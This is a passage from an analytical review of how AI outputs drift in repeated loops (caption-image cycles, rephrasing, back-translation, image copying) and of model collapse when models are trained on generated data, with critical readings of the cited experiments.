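Commercial models also lose content in such loops, often within a few rounds. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Saying the Unsaid*, started with descriptions of two common things side by side and ran five rounds in which DALL·E 3 generated an image and GPT-4o captioned it. They tested each of 400 pairs three times and counted how often both things were still in the description. For 246 pairs, at least one thing was missing at some point. In their examples, a pig replaced a cow and a balloon replaced a cherry.

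Zhao and colleagues use a pair's survival rate as a measure of how strongly a system associates the two things. Survival was almost unrelated to how similar the two things were in meaning or appearance. But pairs that survived in OpenAI's system also tended to survive in systems from StepFun and Qwen, with correlations of about 0.5. Each rate comes from only 15 descriptions, so the true correlations may be higher.

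These results may depend less on associations between things than on how well each thing survives on its own. Even when the loop started with only one thing, that thing disappeared or changed within five rounds in 26% of cases. Something that is hard to draw or recognise would lower the survival rate of every pair it belongs to, probably in all three systems. Isolating the effect of association would require comparing each pair's survival rate with the rates for its two members alone.

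Diesendruck, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Learning How to Ask*, observed that loops stay closer to their starting point when they begin with a picture than with a vague text. Their loop that started from the text "a happy day" moved from a wedding photo shoot to an ordinary walk in a garden. When they started from a picture, the images stayed similar, in one example for 20 rounds. The researchers suggest that a picture specifies more than a short text does.

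That can't be the whole explanation, because a loop that begins with a text has a picture after half a round. If the loop had no memory, it would then behave exactly like one that had begun with that picture. But Diesendruck and colleagues' method has a memory. In each round, a model compares the new version with the original and corrects the description. An original picture gives the model many details to check, but if the original is the text "a happy day", pictures of a wedding and of a garden walk both fit it, so the model has nothing to correct. The important difference is probably how much the original specifies and whether the loop keeps using it. The evidence is a few example sequences.

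### Texts that models rewrite

Loops of text don't need a second model, since a language model can rewrite its own output. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, started with 20 texts written by people and had six models rephrase them, take inspiration from them or continue them. Each round used only the output of the previous one. After 50 rounds, they compared the toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length of the texts with those of the originals, using a straight line:

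final value = I + s × initial value

They define the attractor as the value that this line leaves unchanged, I/(1−s), and its strength as 1−s. At a strength of 0, the differences between the original texts survive in full, and at 1, none survive. If the pull is constant, a strength of 0.5 over 50 rounds means that the texts move only 1.4% of the remaining distance to the attractor each round.

The attractors were strongest when the models continued the text and weakest when they rephrased it. The Bayesian account predicts this, because the input constrains the output less in continuation than in rephrasing. Toxicity had stronger attractors than the other properties, and it quickly fell to nearly zero. The position of an attractor depended on the model. Texts became shorter with GPT-3.5 and longer with GPT-4o-mini. In one comparison, Mistral 7B's texts were less toxic than Llama 3 8B's after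 one round but much more toxic after nine.

A straight line gives only one attractor, even if the texts gather in two places. With both Llama models, positivity developed two peaks, and the calculated attractor could lie between them, where there are few texts. Perez and colleagues also deliberately avoid assuming that language models have priors. Their attractors describe where the texts go, and the researchers did not test whether the models would write such texts without any input.

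For positivity, the attractor's position also depended on the task. The model receives the instruction again in every round, so each task may have its own prior. That would reconcile the result with the theorem, in which the amount of information passed along affects only how fast the outputs drift, not where they end up.

### Cycles and new sentences

Geng and colleagues had models rephrase single sentences repeatedly and tracked the exact wording. With greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most probable next token, the output usually soon settled into a fixed sentence or a short cycle. Qwen 2.5 7B, for example, alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue".

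Loops that use greedy decoding must eventually cycle. The same sentence always produces the same output, and there are only finitely many sentences of limited length, so some sentence must recur, and everything after it repeats. A cycle alone is therefore not evidence about a prior. The experiment's new finding is that the cycles are short and begin early.

Longer cycles are apparently uncommon in related tasks too. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had eight models paraphrase English sentences 15 times, choosing the most probable of ten candidates in each round. Each paraphrase tended to resemble the one from two rounds earlier. The pattern persisted when they alternated between four prompts or four models, and they found similar cycles in translation and in polishing texts. A likely reason is that a model that has to reword a sentence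 can't leave it alone, so alternating between two favoured wordings is the closest it can come to keeping the sentence unchanged.

With random sampling, the sentences keep changing for much longer. Geng and colleagues ran GPT-4o-mini for 500 rounds from 150 starting sentences of each kind:

| Source of the starting sentences | Different sentences after 50 rounds | Different sentences after 500 rounds | Runs with new sentences in the last 50 rounds |
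|---|---|---|---|
| Film scripts | 24 | 104 | 67% |
| Book summaries | 24 | 106 | 66% |
| News | 31 | 163 | 76% |

New sentences are consistent with the theorem, because a stationary distribution can include many wordings, some of which differ only slightly. To see whether the runs had settled, Geng and colleagues estimated the probabilities of moving between common sentences from the first half of each run, then calculated the stationary distribution from these probabilities. This distribution predicted the second half slightly worse than assuming that each sentence would remain as common as in the first half. They conclude that the runs had not settled after 500 rounds.

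### Repeated translation

A text can lose its facts long before its wording settles. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, translated English texts of 100 to 200 words into another language and back 100 times. In one news story, a lorry driver was fined after stone slabs fell off his vehicle and wrecked a passing car. After ten rounds through Thai with Llama 3.1 8B, a bus was fined instead. After 100 rounds, a small car received compensation for a collision with a rock that had caused an explosion.

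On news stories, factual accuracy fell roughly five times as fast when the text was translated through Thai as through French. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that this is because the models were trained on less Thai. When each round went through French, Thai, Chinese and German in random order, with translations from a random mix of Llama and Mistral, about 5% of the facts still matched the original after ten rounds and 4% after 100. With simpler mixtures of two languages, accuracy fell more slowly but also ended at 4%.

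The different speeds and the common end value are consistent with a loop whose output eventually stops depending on its starting text. They don't show that the loop moves toward a prior, because a text that changes at random would also lose nearly all of its original facts. To tell the two apart, one would have to check whether texts about different events become more similar to one another and to what the model writes unprompted.

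### Copying pictures without captions

Models that edit pictures can receive the previous picture directly, with no caption in between. *Banana100* had Nano Banana Pro make an exact replica of a picture, then a replica of the replica, and so on for 100 steps, starting from 12 pictures that included a skyscraper, a peacock feather and a misty forest. Noise became obvious after about five to ten steps and some pictures took on a green tint, but the pictures did not turn into lighthouses.

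The magnified copying error from the fish experiment helps explain the difference. If each step keeps half the distance from the prior mean and adds an error of one unit, the chain ends two units from the mean. If each step keeps 99% of the distance, the chain ends 100 units away. A model that copies very faithfully is pulled only weakly toward its prior, but its errors accumulate, and it can end up with pictures that it would never produce from an empty prompt.

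Three other models also accumulated defects, but of different kinds. Nano Banana 2 Fast added wrinkles along the outlines of objects, FLUX.2 [dev] added scattered points, and Qwen Image Edit simplified textures and duplicated objects. Some changes, however, seem to move the image toward something simpler. In a grid of cartoon portraits with red, orange, purple and blue eyes, only red and blue eyes remained within five steps.

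Adding a bottleneck had the opposite effect. The researchers had Nano Banana Pro reduce a picture to patches of colour and outlines, then rebuild it from these. The noise disappeared, but little of the original content survived repeated rounds. The bottleneck apparently removes the accumulated errors along with details the user wanted to keep.

*Agent Banana* (2026) describes a subtler change in repeated editing, which it calls "prior-induced editing drift". The parts of a picture that the user did not ask to change gradually take on the generator's typical texture and style. The drift is easy to miss because each version can look realistic on its own. Comparing these textures with those in the generator's unprompted pictures would test whether the prior causes the drift.

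Automatic checks would not reliably detect either problem. Of the 23 picture-quality measures tested in the replica experiment, 21 gave at least some noisy pictures better scores than the cleaner ones. Nano Banana Pro's summaries of its reasoning did not mention the noise until step 20 to 37 on average, depending on the picture.

### Two models without a common prior

Some premises of the convergence theorem hold better for these loops than for people. Each round is usually a separate call to the model, so only the previous output can influence the next one. Random sampling also gives nearly every sentence or picture at least a tiny probability, but greedy decoding does not.

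The premise that each step samples from a posterior is more clearly false. Hintze and colleagues used a guidance scale of 7.5, which strongly exaggerates the evidence from the caption. They also ran LLaVA at temperatures as low as 0.1, which raises each token's probability to the tenth power before sampling. Both settings make the most typical output for a given input more common than it would be under Bayes' rule.

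A loop of two models may also fail to meet the theorem's requirement that both alternating steps come from one joint distribution. In a picture loop, that distribution would give how often each picture occurs together with each caption. An image generator learns the probabilities of pictures given captions, and a captioning model learns the probabilities of captions given pictures. If they learned from different data, there may be no joint distribution that fits both.

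Suppose, for example, that pictures are either dramatic or plain, and that 20% of the pictures in each model's training data are dramatic. In the image generator's data, the word "dramatic" appears in the captions of 80% of the dramatic pictures and 5% of the plain ones. By Bayes' rule, the generator should draw a dramatic picture 80% of the time if the caption contains the word, and 5% if it does not.

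The captioning model learned from writers who used the word more often than those who captioned the generator's training pictures. It uses the word for 90% of dramatic pictures and 30% of plain ones. The probability that the next picture is dramatic is therefore 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 72.5% after a dramatic picture and 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 27.5% after a plain one. In the long run, half of the pictures are dramatic, although only a fifth were in the data that both models learned from. If the captioning model had used the word as often as the generator's training captions did, the long-run share of dramatic pictures would have been 20%.

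The captions also settle at a new value, which matches neither model's prior. The word "dramatic" appears in 60% of them, compared with 20% in the generator's training data and 42% in the captioning model's.

One can detect such a mismatch without running the loop. The word "dramatic" multiplies the generator's odds of producing a dramatic picture by 76, while a dramatic picture multiplies the captioning model's odds of using the word by 21. These factors would be equal if both models followed the same joint distribution. Checking this for real pictures and captions would be much harder, because it requires probabilities that many systems do not provide.

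Using one company's system both to draw and to describe pictures does not guarantee a match either. Training may never have required the system's two parts to agree, just as BERT's probabilities for different gaps in a sentence may be inconsistent with each other.

### What an end point reveals

If runs from many different inputs end at the same outputs, those outputs reflect the loop and not the inputs. They show what the whole system, including its models, instructions and sampling settings, tends to produce and preserve. This is useful to anyone who plans to run that system unattended.

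The end points do not show which part of the system is responsible, or whether the outputs are common outside the loop. A motif can also be common because the loop rarely leaves it, as with the dots that people remember more precisely in some places than in others. A lighthouse in a storm is easy to describe in a few words and to redraw from them, unlike eight travellers discussing a risky plan. Lighthouses could therefore dominate the final pictures even if the generator seldom drew them from an empty prompt. A common motif also does not prove that such pictures were common in the training data, since the output prior can differ from the training frequencies.

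Changing one part at a time can narrow down the cause. If plain descriptions removed the storms, the instruction would be responsible. If a new captioning model changed the mix of motifs but a new generator did not, the captions would be the likely cause. Longer captions would test whether the two models fit one joint distribution and sample from it. If they do, longer captions should slow the drift but leave the final mix of pictures unchanged. A different final mix would mean that at least one of those two assumptions is false.

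### Remedies

Lowering the temperature helps preserve a text's content. In Mohamed and colleagues' tests with translation through French, factual accuracy at a temperature near zero fell slightly in the first two rounds and then stayed stable, while at a temperature of 1 it kept falling. Prompts that explicitly forbade adding, leaving out or changing details also preserved more of the content. Both tests used only 30 news stories and one small model. Accuracy probably stays stable at low temperature because the text almost stops changing, which is the same effect as the short cycles under greedy decoding.

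Raising the temperature helped much less in the picture loops. The same motifs appeared at all seven settings, and more randomness in LLaVA's wording did not keep the runs near their starting prompts. For rephrasing, Perez and colleagues even found that higher temperatures strengthened the attractors of Llama 3 8B.

Using several models is not a reliable remedy either. When Mohamed and colleagues mixed Llama and Mistral, translations through Thai lost fewer facts than with Mistral alone but more than with Llama alone. Through French, the mixture did slightly worse than either model. In Geng and colleagues' rephrasing experiment, sentences still recurred when GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek V4 Flash alternated.

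Comparing each round's output with the original adds information the loop would otherwise lose. Diesendruck and colleagues used the differences between the original picture and the regenerated one to improve the caption over four rounds. A language model that saw only the captions answered 65% of questions about ordinary photographs correctly with the improved captions and 63% with captions written in a single step. For charts, the figures were 51% and 48%. These gains are small for the extra rounds of generation, although the comparison was with a strong captioning model.

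Zhao and colleagues tried a different approach for combinations that the models often failed to produce, such as an object shown on a television screen. They added a third concept that the models associated with both of the original ones, and the share of combinations that failed fell from 74% to 43%. The extra concept makes the requested combination more typical for the models, but it also adds something to the picture that the user did not request.

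Developers have begun to train models on repeated editing. *ACEdit* (2026) describes a version of FLUX.2 Klein fine-tuned for long editing sequences. In tests of 20 steps, most of which were instructions to keep the image as it was, the original model accumulated colour shifts and lost detail. The fine-tuned model preserved the scene better and still made the requested changes. *MTEdit* (2026) reports that training on sequences of edits improved a Qwen model's ability to follow instructions and preserve content in all eight rounds of its test. Most of the other models, including commercial ones, lost quality as the editing continued.

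All of these remedies except higher temperatures and mixtures of models are meant to keep the output close to the original. That won't make a loop produce varied ideas, because even a loop that copies its input perfectly adds nothing new. For that, Hintze and colleagues suggest rewarding novelty, deliberately disturbing the loop or involving people, but they tested none of these.

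## Training new models on model outputs

A model trained on another model's outputs can learn the defects in those outputs. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) made this problem widely known as model collapse. In the paper's definition, successive models first lose rare content and later converge on a narrow range of outputs that barely resembles the original data.

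Their language experiment used OPT-125m, a small model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, had it continue every 64-token passage with another 64 tokens, and trained the next model on the continuations. They repeated this over several generations and measured perplexity on real articles. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts a text better. Fine-tuning on real articles had reduced it from 115 to 34, and training on generated text raised it by 20 to 28 points. The increase was minor when each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data.

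This experiment mixes several causes. The models wrote their continuations with beam search, which looks for highly probable text instead of sampling, so rare wordings would have become less common even with unlimited output. Without beam search, finite samples would still lose rare items by chance, and each new model would still shift the data toward its own inductive bias. Researchers can study these two effects separately in simpler models.

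### Losing rare items by chance

Suppose a word accounts for one in every 1,000 words of a language, and each model learns word frequencies from 1,000 words written by the previous model. The word has a 37% chance of being absent from the first sample. For a word ten times as common, the chance is less than one in 20,000. If a model simply copies the frequencies in its sample, an absent word gets a probability of zero and never returns. Rare words therefore tend to disappear first, and eventually only one word remains.

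When words are lost only by chance, a word's expected share of the next sample equals its current share. Shumailov and colleagues use this to show that a word's probability of being the last one left equals its original share. If two words start at 60% and 40%, the more common one is the last one left in 60% of chains.

With continuous quantities, chance reduces the spread. In a simple example, 100 samples are drawn from a bell curve, and a new curve is fitted to them by maximum likelihood, which chooses the mean and variance that make the samples most probable. The next 100 samples are drawn from the new curve, and the process repeats. The fitted mean is the samples' average, so the samples are slightly closer to it on average than to the mean of the curve they came from. With n samples, the expected variance is therefore (n−1)/n of the previous variance. For n = 100, it falls by 1% per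 generation, and after 100 generations it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the original.

Most runs lose more variance than this, because a few runs with unusually large variances raise the average. A typical run keeps only about 13%. Dividing by 99 instead of 100 when estimating the variance removes the 1% loss, so the expected variance stays constant. But the typical run still falls to about 36%, because random changes multiply, and a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the original. Shumailov and colleagues prove that even with this correction, the variance shrinks to zero with probability 1.

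Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, simulated 10,000 runs of a similar process in which the mean was known. The variance was below 5% of its original value in about 10% of the runs after 100 generations and in over 70% after 500. In the most extreme run, the variance had grown more than 10,000-fold.

Larger samples slow the loss of variance. With a million samples per generation, the expected variance would take about 10,000 generations to fall by 1%. Rare items can still be lost, because any finite sample will miss things that are rare enough.

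### Learners with expectations about frequencies

Reali and Griffiths (2009), in *The evolution of frequency distributions*, studied chains of learners who have a prior over word frequencies. Suppose an object has two names, and a learner hears N uses, x of them of the first name. With a symmetric Beta prior, a standard distribution for unknown proportions, the learner estimates the first name's share as if it had also heard each name a extra times:

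expected share = (x + a) / (N + 2a)

If a is below 1, the prior favours one name being used nearly all the time. If a is above 1, it favours both names being in regular use. For learners who hear ten uses and sample from their posterior, the formulas of Reali and Griffiths give these results:

| Imagined uses of each name (a) | Chance that an absent name returns with the next learner | Long-run share of learners who use both names |
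|---|---|---|
| 0.026 | 2% | 7% |
| 1 | 48% | 82% |
| 4.38 | 88% | 97% |

For any a, the formula puts the rarer name's expected share slightly above its share of the sample, so a small a doesn't itself push the name out. The name disappears by chance, and it rarely returns if a is small but returns almost at once if a is large. The same mathematics describes genetic drift in biology, where mutation reintroduces lost gene variants.

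The values 0.026 and 4.38 are the best fits to two experiments with people. In one, 50 students formed ten chains of five and learned two invented names for each of six objects. By the fourth generation, every object had only one name. In the other, students watched ten coin tosses and predicted ten more, and each student's predictions became the tosses shown to the next. The chains started with nine tosses of one kind and one of the other, and nine of the ten chains moved toward equal numbers.

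A test with a single generation had shown little preference for one name. The average student used each name about as often as in training, and only 6 of 30 students used a single name for every object. The fitted prior doesn't fully explain the chains. It predicts that at least 45% of the objects that started with five uses of each name would still have both names after four students, but none did. The students seem to have favoured one name more actively than a symmetric Beta prior allows.

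A prior favors one form if the learner imagines more uses of it than of the other. Suppose learners imagine two uses of a regular verb form and 0.2 uses of an irregular one. If they sample, the irregular form ends up with an average share of 0.2/2.2, or 9%, whatever share it started with. By chance alone, an irregular form that started at 60% would take over in 60% of chains.

Neural networks can supply such a direction. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) describes chains by Carcassi, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik, each with 300 generations of ten small networks. The networks learned quantifiers, which are expressions such as "all" or "at least three". "At least three" is monotone because "at least three dogs are barking" stays true if another dog joins in, while "an even number" is not monotone because the extra dog would make the sentence false. The paper reports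 that individual networks had already shown a bias toward monotone quantifiers, and that the chains produced them from random starting points.

### Replacing data or adding to it

In the examples so far, each generation's data replaced the previous generation's. Suppose each model uses 100 samples to estimate only the mean of a bell curve with a variance of 1. Every generation then adds 0.01 to the expected squared error, which reaches 1 after 100 generations.

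If the generated data are added to the original data instead, the error stays bounded. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) shows that with only 100 real samples, all supplied at the start, the error stays between 0.01 and 0.02 however many generations follow. The original samples remain in the dataset, and each new batch is a smaller share of the total, so its errors affect the estimate less.

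In *When Models Don't Collapse*, Barzilai and Shamir (2025) extend this result to many other kinds of model fitted by maximum likelihood. Their process starts with n real samples, and each generation adds n samples from the latest model. After 1,000 generations, only about 0.1% of the data are real. They prove that the final model is still very likely to be close to the true one, with an error of order 1/√n that does not grow with the number of generations. The n needed for this guarantee does grow, but only as a power of the logarithm of the number of generations.

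The proof requires that the model's probabilities change smoothly with its parameters and that every parameter detectably affect the data. Barzilai and Shamir think neural networks mostly meet these conditions, at least approximately. The second condition seems doubtful for large networks, where many different weight settings give nearly the same outputs.

Without such conditions, keeping the original data is not enough. For any sample size, Barzilai and Shamir construct a family of distributions for which the first model is excellent but the second has a substantial chance of being bad. In another family, collapse eventually occurs for every sample size, and the delay gained from larger samples can be arbitrarily small. In both cases, maximum likelihood works well on real data alone. This kind of failure can occur when a slightly wrong first model occasionally produces an output that never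 appears in real data, and a badly wrong distribution makes that output enormously more probable. These families are artificial, but they disprove the general claim that accumulating data prevents collapse.

### When new real data keep arriving

Turgeman and Tirer also consider a pool that receives new real data in every round, mixed with generated data that nobody can tell apart from them. Let αₜ be the expected generated share of the batch added in round t, nₜ its size and Nₜ₊₁ the size of the pool afterwards. For bell curves, they prove that the fitted distribution converges to the true one exactly when

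Σₜ (1−αₜ) × nₜ/Nₜ₊₁ = ∞

Each term is the fraction of the whole pool made up of real data added in that round. If all batches are the same size, the factor nₜ/Nₜ₊₁ shrinks roughly like 1/t. Having 1% real data in every batch is then enough, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. The real share may even fall toward zero, as long as it falls no faster than 1/ln t. If it falls like 1/√t, the sum is finite and some error always remains.

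Convergence can be extremely slow, though. As long as less than half of each batch is generated, the squared error shrinks at the same rate as with real data alone. But at 90% generated data, halving the squared error takes 32 times as much data, and at 99% it takes about 10¹⁵ times as much. In a simulation with a million samples, 90% to 95% of them generated, discarding the generated samples would have made the estimate as accurate as having about 1,000 times as many real ones.

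Turgeman and Tirer also retrained a diffusion model on small photographs. When every batch included some real pictures, image quality was always better than at the start. Without real pictures, quality never improved, but its decline was limited. When the generated share was high, quality eventually stopped improving, although the theory for bell curves suggests it would continue to improve. They say a simple training procedure and a small model may be responsible.

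Researchers disagree about collapse partly because they define it differently. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) counts a model as collapsed if its error is much larger than it would have been with the same amount of natural data. By that standard, the process with 90% generated data collapses even though it converges to the truth. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse. The warning and the convergence proof can both be correct because they concern different models and standards.

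### Longer training for later learners

The theorem that Bayesian chains converge to their prior assumes that every learner gets the same amount of data. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (Chazelle and Wang, 2016) shows that a chain can preserve its content without any new real data if the amount each learner gets grows along the chain. If there are finitely many possible languages, the amount only has to grow with the logarithm of the learner's position in the chain.

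Logarithmic growth is enough because the risk of choosing the wrong language falls exponentially with the number of examples. Suppose m examples leave a risk of e^(−m/10). If learner number t gets 20 × ln t examples, its risk is 1/t². The thousandth learner needs 138 examples and the millionth needs 276. The risks of all later learners have a finite sum, and giving every learner extra examples can make that sum as small as one wants.

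Continuous quantities need much faster growth because a learner never gets them exactly right. For a bell curve, Chazelle and Wang show that a roughly linear increase is enough. Roughly logarithmic growth is enough when learners pick their teachers at random, probably for the same reason that accumulating data helps, which is that some learners still learn from early, accurate sources.

Xu and colleagues' work on replaced data shows why an inductive bias makes the problem worse. Random errors partly cancel, so a hundred steps in random directions typically end only about ten steps from the start, compared with a hundred if every step goes the same way. In their examples with bell curves, the sample size has to grow slightly faster than t if the estimates of the mean are unbiased, and faster than t² if every estimate also contains a small error in a fixed direction, about as large as the random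 error.

### Language models trained on their own text

In a letter to *Nature*, *Cultural evolution can help to interpret AI model collapse*, Smith, Kirby and colleagues (2024) connected collapse with the study of human culture. Ren and colleagues (2024) developed the connection mathematically in *Bias amplification in language model evolution*. According to Guo, Wu and Yiu's summary of that result in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026), if a language model learns from examples in its prompt in an approximately Bayesian way, its prior has a stronger effect each time it learns from its own outputs. In a chain of samplers, this process converges to the prior. Ren and colleagues' experiments used prompts and left the model's weights fixed.

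Guo and colleagues instead retrained LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, two open models with about seven billion parameters each, for ten generations. Each generation's model generated 50,000 passages, which became the next generation's training data. Guo and colleagues always fine-tuned the original base model rather than the previous generation's, so every model started with the same prior, as the theorem assumes.

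Guo and colleagues mainly measured compositionality, which is how systematically the form of a sentence follows from its meaning. For example, "Anna sent a letter to Paul" and "The nurse handed a cup to the patient" describe similar events with the same structure. The score is the correlation, across pairs of sentences, between differences in meaning and differences in structure. According to a theory based on experiments with people, a language becomes more regular because people have to learn it, but it eventually loses useful distinctions if they don't need it to communicate. The researchers therefore predicted that compositionality would rise and then fall.

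In LLaMA-2 it rose from 0.41 to 0.47 by the third generation and fell to 0.31 by the tenth. Guo and colleagues then compared two filters that each kept 70% of the passages. One chose passages at random. The other kept those that a larger model scored highest, based on whether it could answer questions from the text, whether the statements were consistent and whether a summary preserved the meaning.

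| LLaMA-2 | Start | Generation 10, no filter | Generation 10, random filter | Generation 10, task-based filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compositionality | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| Accuracy on new combinations of words and structures | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Share of regular verb forms | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.71 |

Only the task-based filter maintained compositionality. Both filters removed the same amount of text, so the difference must have come from which passages they removed. Scores from a model of a different family gave nearly the same result, 0.47.

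It is less clear that communication was the cause. A larger model trained on human text evaluated every passage, so the filter brought in information from outside the chain, as the blurred copy of the original picture did in the earlier example. A filter that merely selected text resembling human writing might have worked as well, but Guo and colleagues did not test one. They acknowledge that their filter only evaluates text and does not take part in a conversation, and that combining three scores makes it unclear which score matters.

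The evidence for the predicted rise has weaknesses too. To check that the rise did not come from removing inconsistencies in the starting text, Guo and colleagues repeated the experiment with perfectly regular artificial text. Compositionality rose from 0.52 to 0.54, then fell to 0.33. A rise of 0.02 is small for a result based on five runs, since the original unfiltered runs ended with scores from 0.29 to 0.33. In the published procedure, the untouched base model writes the first generation's training text, so the artificial text could have influenced the chain only through the prompts. Similar end points would then be weak evidence that the starting text's influence had faded.

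The later fall in correlation may partly reflect a shrinking range of meanings, since correlations tend to weaken when the things being compared become more alike. A measure of the variety of meanings fell from 12.4 to 7.2. The drop in accuracy on new combinations suggests that the models also lost some ability.

Guo and colleagues make some errors in describing earlier research. They seem to misattribute the *Nature* letter to Shumailov and colleagues. They cite Reali and Griffiths on the loss of rare forms, but every object in those experiments appeared ten times, so the experiments could not compare rare objects with common ones. They also write that people's chains converged on rising lines wherever they started, although three of the 32 chains described earlier settled on falling lines.

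### Which things disappear, and what replaces them

The statistical account predicts that rare patterns disappear first. In the unfiltered LLaMA-2 runs, the rarest quarter of grammatical constructions kept 32% of its original variety, compared with 88% for the most common quarter. Rhetorical questions and sentences such as "It was John who called" disappeared earlier than simple sentences with a verb and an object.

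Guo and colleagues argue that ordinary model collapse cannot explain the order in which constructions disappear because it predicts uniform decline. But Shumailov and colleagues explicitly predict that rare content disappears first, and a construction's frequency correlated at 0.73 with how long it survived. Showing that the type of construction also matters would require comparing equally common constructions.

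The claimed match with human data is also weaker than it sounds. Guo and colleagues report an R² of 0.94 as agreement with a curve from research on people, but according to their graph's caption, this value measures how well a line fits the models' own results. The slopes are similar (−8.0 for the models and −7.2 for people), but many processes that remove rare items could produce a similar slope.

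Verb forms provide better evidence of a learner's bias. By the third generation, the models had begun to replace "wrung" with "wringed", while the much more common "went" mostly lasted until the tenth. Chance can explain the loss of "wrung" but not the appearance of "wringed", which human writers hardly ever use, so the models must have extended the regular pattern to a new verb. Regular forms also became more common in German and Turkish. The result is surprising and deserves replication, because every generation started again from a base model that had already learned the irregular forms from human text.

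The outputs of the separate runs also became more alike. A measure of the difference between them fell from 0.042 to 0.019 over ten generations. Chance alone would have made them diverge, so something systematic must have affected all the runs.

That force may not have been an inductive bias, because the sampling settings were also the same in every run. Guo and colleagues generated text at a temperature of 0.8, which turns odds of 50 to 1 against a rare word into 133 to 1. They also excluded the least probable tokens, which make up about 5% of the probability at each step. These settings remove rare wordings however large the sample is. They may explain much of the drift, since a base model has little to learn from a large and faithful sample of its own text. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 sped up all the measured changes, and compositionality ended at 0.24. Unfiltered runs at a temperature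 of 1 with no excluded tokens would show how much drift remains without these settings.

One of Guo and colleagues' measures is evidence against narrowing, although they interpret it as a sign of narrowing. The Zipf exponent, which describes how steeply word frequency declines from common to rare words, fell from 1.07 to 0.82. On the fitted curve, the most common word was 138 times as frequent as the hundredth most common at first and 44 times as frequent at the end, so the frequencies became more even. The number of different words fell by half, from 28,412 to 14,209, which is a clearer sign of narrowing.

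Iterated learning can thus extend the statistical account to cover what replaces a lost form and whether independent chains reach the same result. To separate bias from chance, researchers could start many chains with regular and irregular forms that are equally rare, and sample without distortion. If chance alone causes the losses, both kinds should disappear equally often. If the learners favour regularity, the irregular forms should disappear more often, and a different kind of learner might reverse the result.

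### How far real training differs

Developers train new models on datasets that still contain human text, and the generated text on the web comes from many models of different ages, not just the previous one. Live Science's *How can we prevent AI models from cannibalizing themselves* reports that no deployed system is known to have collapsed. It also describes a 2026 study in which adding a single human-made data point prevented collapse. That study used statistical models much simpler than chatbots, as Tom's Guide's *AI is destroying itself with 'data cannibalism'* notes. Preventing collapse here also cannot mean recovering the original distribution, because one data point contains very little information about it.

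Developers also generate training data on purpose. *NeMo Data Designer* (2026), which describes software for this, cites a guide to producing trillions of synthetic tokens and a method that rephrases web pages. Each rephrasing starts from a human document, so the training data still includes information from outside the model. The rephrased text can still take on the model's preferred style, even if it keeps the facts.

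Selection is another difference, and it can help or harm. Developers can exclude many errors by keeping only computer-checked proofs and programs that pass tests. But people also choose which outputs to publish, and if they prefer typical answers, as chatbot raters seem to, their choices reduce variety further. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites a proof that biased selection can speed up collapse. *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025) argues that such loops gradually adapt content to the preferences of models instead of people, which makes continued human involvement more important.

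Developers could easily miss this kind of loss if they only count how many outputs fall into each category. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (Zhang, Du and Luhan, 2026) retrained an image generator on real pictures of clothing and accessories mixed with its predecessor's outputs, some altered with random noise. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated pictures as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. The noise had caused the classifier to label pictures of other items as bags and had made the actual bags less typical.
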